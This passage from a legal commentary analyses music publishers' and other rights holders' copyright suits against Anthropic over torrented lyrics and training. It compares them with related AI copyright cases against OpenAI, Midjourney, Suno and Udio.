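After the books case revealed that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books, the publishers tried to add a piracy claim to their first suit. They wanted to separate the downloading from the training, as Alsup had done, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II* (2025). Judge Lee refused in October 2025. So the publishers brought the claim in a second suit on 28 January 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). That suit also names Amodei and Mann as defendants.

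The publishers allege that Anthropic obtained lyrics and sheet music with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload parts of it to others at the same time. Uploading may infringe the separate right to distribute a work. Even if training on a songbook is fair use, that may not excuse the uploading, because training does not seem to require sending copies to other people.

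On 4 November 2026 Judge Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, Law360 reported. According to Music Business Worldwide, the motions due for hearing that day challenged only parts of the suit. Anthropic asked the judge to dismiss the claims about Claude's output and the removal of copyright notices, and Amodei asked her to dismiss the claim that he had directly infringed copyright. Anthropic did not ask her to dismiss the core claims, that it had torrented lyrics and copied them for training. Judges rarely dismiss claims that nobody has challenged, so those claims have probably survived.

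The motions did not depend on fair use either. Anthropic objected to the output claim mainly because the complaint gave no examples. Amodei argued that the publishers alleged "zero facts" about copying by him personally. According to PayAuthors, the publishers answered on 31 August that a chief executive is directly liable if he authorises or directs the copying, and that Amodei had told employees to torrent from two pirate libraries. Amodei's motion did not challenge a separate claim that he contributed to infringement by others.

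Anthropic's argument about copyright notices could also affect the first suit. The company says the law forbids removing notices only from a complete work, which for a song means the full composition, and that the publishers never allege it had a full composition. If Judge Lee accepts this, the publishers will have the same difficulty with the 499 songs in that suit because, as far as the public evidence shows, Anthropic collected the lyrics but not the music for most of them.

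BMG sued Anthropic on 17 March 2026 over 493 compositions. Its complaint covers both lyrics that Anthropic allegedly took from public websites and lyrics it allegedly torrented. According to Judge Lee's stay order, some of BMG's songs are also in the publishers' two suits. Anthropic has suggested that the plaintiffs may disagree about who owns those songs, which is plausible because co-writers often have different publishers. In April, the judge asked whether she could decide the summary judgment motions before resolving any ownership disputes. She heard the motions in October, but a dispute over a particular song could still complicate an award of damages.

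Round Hill Music sued on 17 August 2026, and Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued on 28 August. Two of the four counts in the Sony and Warner suit concern torrenting and are against Anthropic and the two founders. The other two, against Anthropic alone, are for direct infringement and for removing copyright notices. The torrenting claims rest on the same pirate downloads as *Bartz*. Sony and Warner allege that Mann and other employees made those downloads. They also want the court to order the destruction of infringing copies and make Anthropic account for its training data.

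Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, counted five music suits against Anthropic by September. Anthropic told Hong that the newest was "recycling allegations" and that *Bartz* had already held that training was fair use. In October, a music holdings company made similar claims about piracy, training and copyright notices, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*.

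The publishers' first suit has no piracy claim, so it depends on fair use and on who is responsible for the output. Their second suit is mainly about how Anthropic obtained its copies, although it includes a training claim. The BMG and the Sony and Warner suits raise both issues. Any claim about training in Round Hill's suit will face the same fair use defence. In April, Judge Lee refused to pause the second suit indefinitely, noting that it contained theories of infringement absent from the first and that a long pause would "more likely delay than expedite" a resolution of all the suits. She also suggested starting with a representative selection of the works in the second suit.

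If Judge Lee follows Alsup, Anthropic could win on training in the first suit and still be exposed on piracy. Chhabria's approach would be better for Anthropic, because he considered the downloads in light of the training they served. The publishers are in an awkward position because they want Judge Lee to treat training and output as one use with one purpose in the first suit, but need her to treat downloading as a separate act in the second, whatever Anthropic planned to do with the files. Anthropic has the opposite problem, since it wants training kept apart from output but would benefit if she treated downloading as part of training.

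A final judgment could also bind Anthropic more widely than it binds music companies. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed new plaintiffs to hold a defendant to its earlier loss on an issue, if the trial judge considers this fair. BMG or Sony might use that rule against Anthropic if it loses. Anthropic could use a win against the publishers in their second suit, but not against BMG or Sony, because they were not parties to the first. Anthropic could respond to BMG or Sony that the Court also warned against relying on one loss when the defendant had won elsewhere. But Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* is less useful for this purpose because that case ended in a settlement.

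### News, pictures and recordings

The ruling's effect on other developers will depend on which facts Judge Lee considers decisive. Williams thinks this case differs substantially from earlier fair use cases because of the infringing output, the effect on lyric websites and Anthropic's admission that it did not need the publishers' works. Other companies could easily distinguish their own cases from a ruling based on those facts, but would find it harder to avoid a general holding about the purpose of training or market dilution.

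Judge Lee is also handling *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, so she will have a chance to apply her reasoning to another developer. By March 2026 the plaintiffs in that case had asked her to hear summary judgment motions by March 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026).

The largest dispute over news and books is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is overseeing about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times* and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not ruled by mid-November. The publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI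 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If each work qualified for a separate award, the minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

Stein could borrow Judge Lee's reasoning on whether to assess training by the purpose of the whole model. Her view of dilution would also be useful to him, since several briefs filed with him dispute that theory. The US government has also filed a brief supporting fair use. Both cases involve disputes about test prompts. OpenAI has argued since 2024 that the *Times* manipulated ChatGPT into repeating its articles, and Anthropic similarly objects to copies that the publishers' investigators requested.

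The news publishers' case against OpenAI, which is before Judge Stein, differs considerably from the music publishers' case. News articles contain more fact than song lyrics, so the second fair use factor favours their owners less. But news publishers have already licensed text to OpenAI for a general language model, which gives them a better example of the market they say they are losing. ChatGPT can also fetch a web page and repeat parts of it in an answer. The Wikimedia Foundation told Stein that training was probably fair use but that this practice probably was not. Judge Lee's ruling may offer little guidance on this practice, because the music publishers' main tests concern lyrics that Claude learned in training. Stein must also follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court that decided both *Texaco* and the case on Google's book search.

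Disney, Warner Bros. and the film studio Universal (a separate company from Universal Music) have brought a closely comparable case over pictures against Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Williams reports that in late August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether the judge should dismiss the claim that Midjourney is liable for its users' infringement. The case is in Los Angeles, so a Ninth Circuit decision in the lyrics case would bind the judge there.

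Judge Lee's answer on who makes a copy would apply well to the studios' case against Midjourney. Someone who types the name of a cartoon character and receives a picture of it has contributed as little as someone who types a song title and receives the lyric. But a ruling that users make the copies would hurt the studios less than the music publishers, because the studios still have a claim based on what users do and the publishers have dropped theirs. Her treatment of synthetic lyrics would be less relevant, because a new lyric in a songwriter's style copies no protected work, whereas a new picture of a protected character can infringe even if no film contains that exact image. Midjourney also can't argue, as Anthropic does, that the disputed works were a tiny part of the training for a model that writes code and answers medical questions.

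The record companies' suit against Suno, in federal court in Massachusetts, is further along on fair use. In March 2026 the court had set summary judgment for 8 January 2027. It has since refused to let the companies add more recordings so that it could decide fair use first, but told them they could file a separate suit. Warner has settled with Suno, while Universal and Sony are still suing.

If Judge Lee accepts dilution as a legal harm, the record companies suing Suno will have a stronger case than the publishers. Suno exists to make music, and its customers can produce a finished track without any other program. Those tracks can compete directly for streams. Anthropic's argument that it collected lyrics as a by-product would not help Suno. If Judge Lee rejects dilution because she finds that competition is not a copyright harm, Suno could use that reasoning almost unchanged, although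 her ruling would not bind a court in Massachusetts.

Her findings on reproduced lyrics would apply less readily to recordings. Copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds, and the Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates them. A Suno track that sounds exactly like a famous singer therefore may not infringe the recording, even if it infringes the song. The record companies depend more than the publishers on the copies made for training.

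A fair use ruling on training might not resolve one of Sony's claims against Udio, another music generator. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed Sony in April 2026 to pursue its allegation that Udio evaded YouTube's protections to copy recordings. That claim concerns how Udio got the recordings, so Sony could win it even if training on them was fair use.
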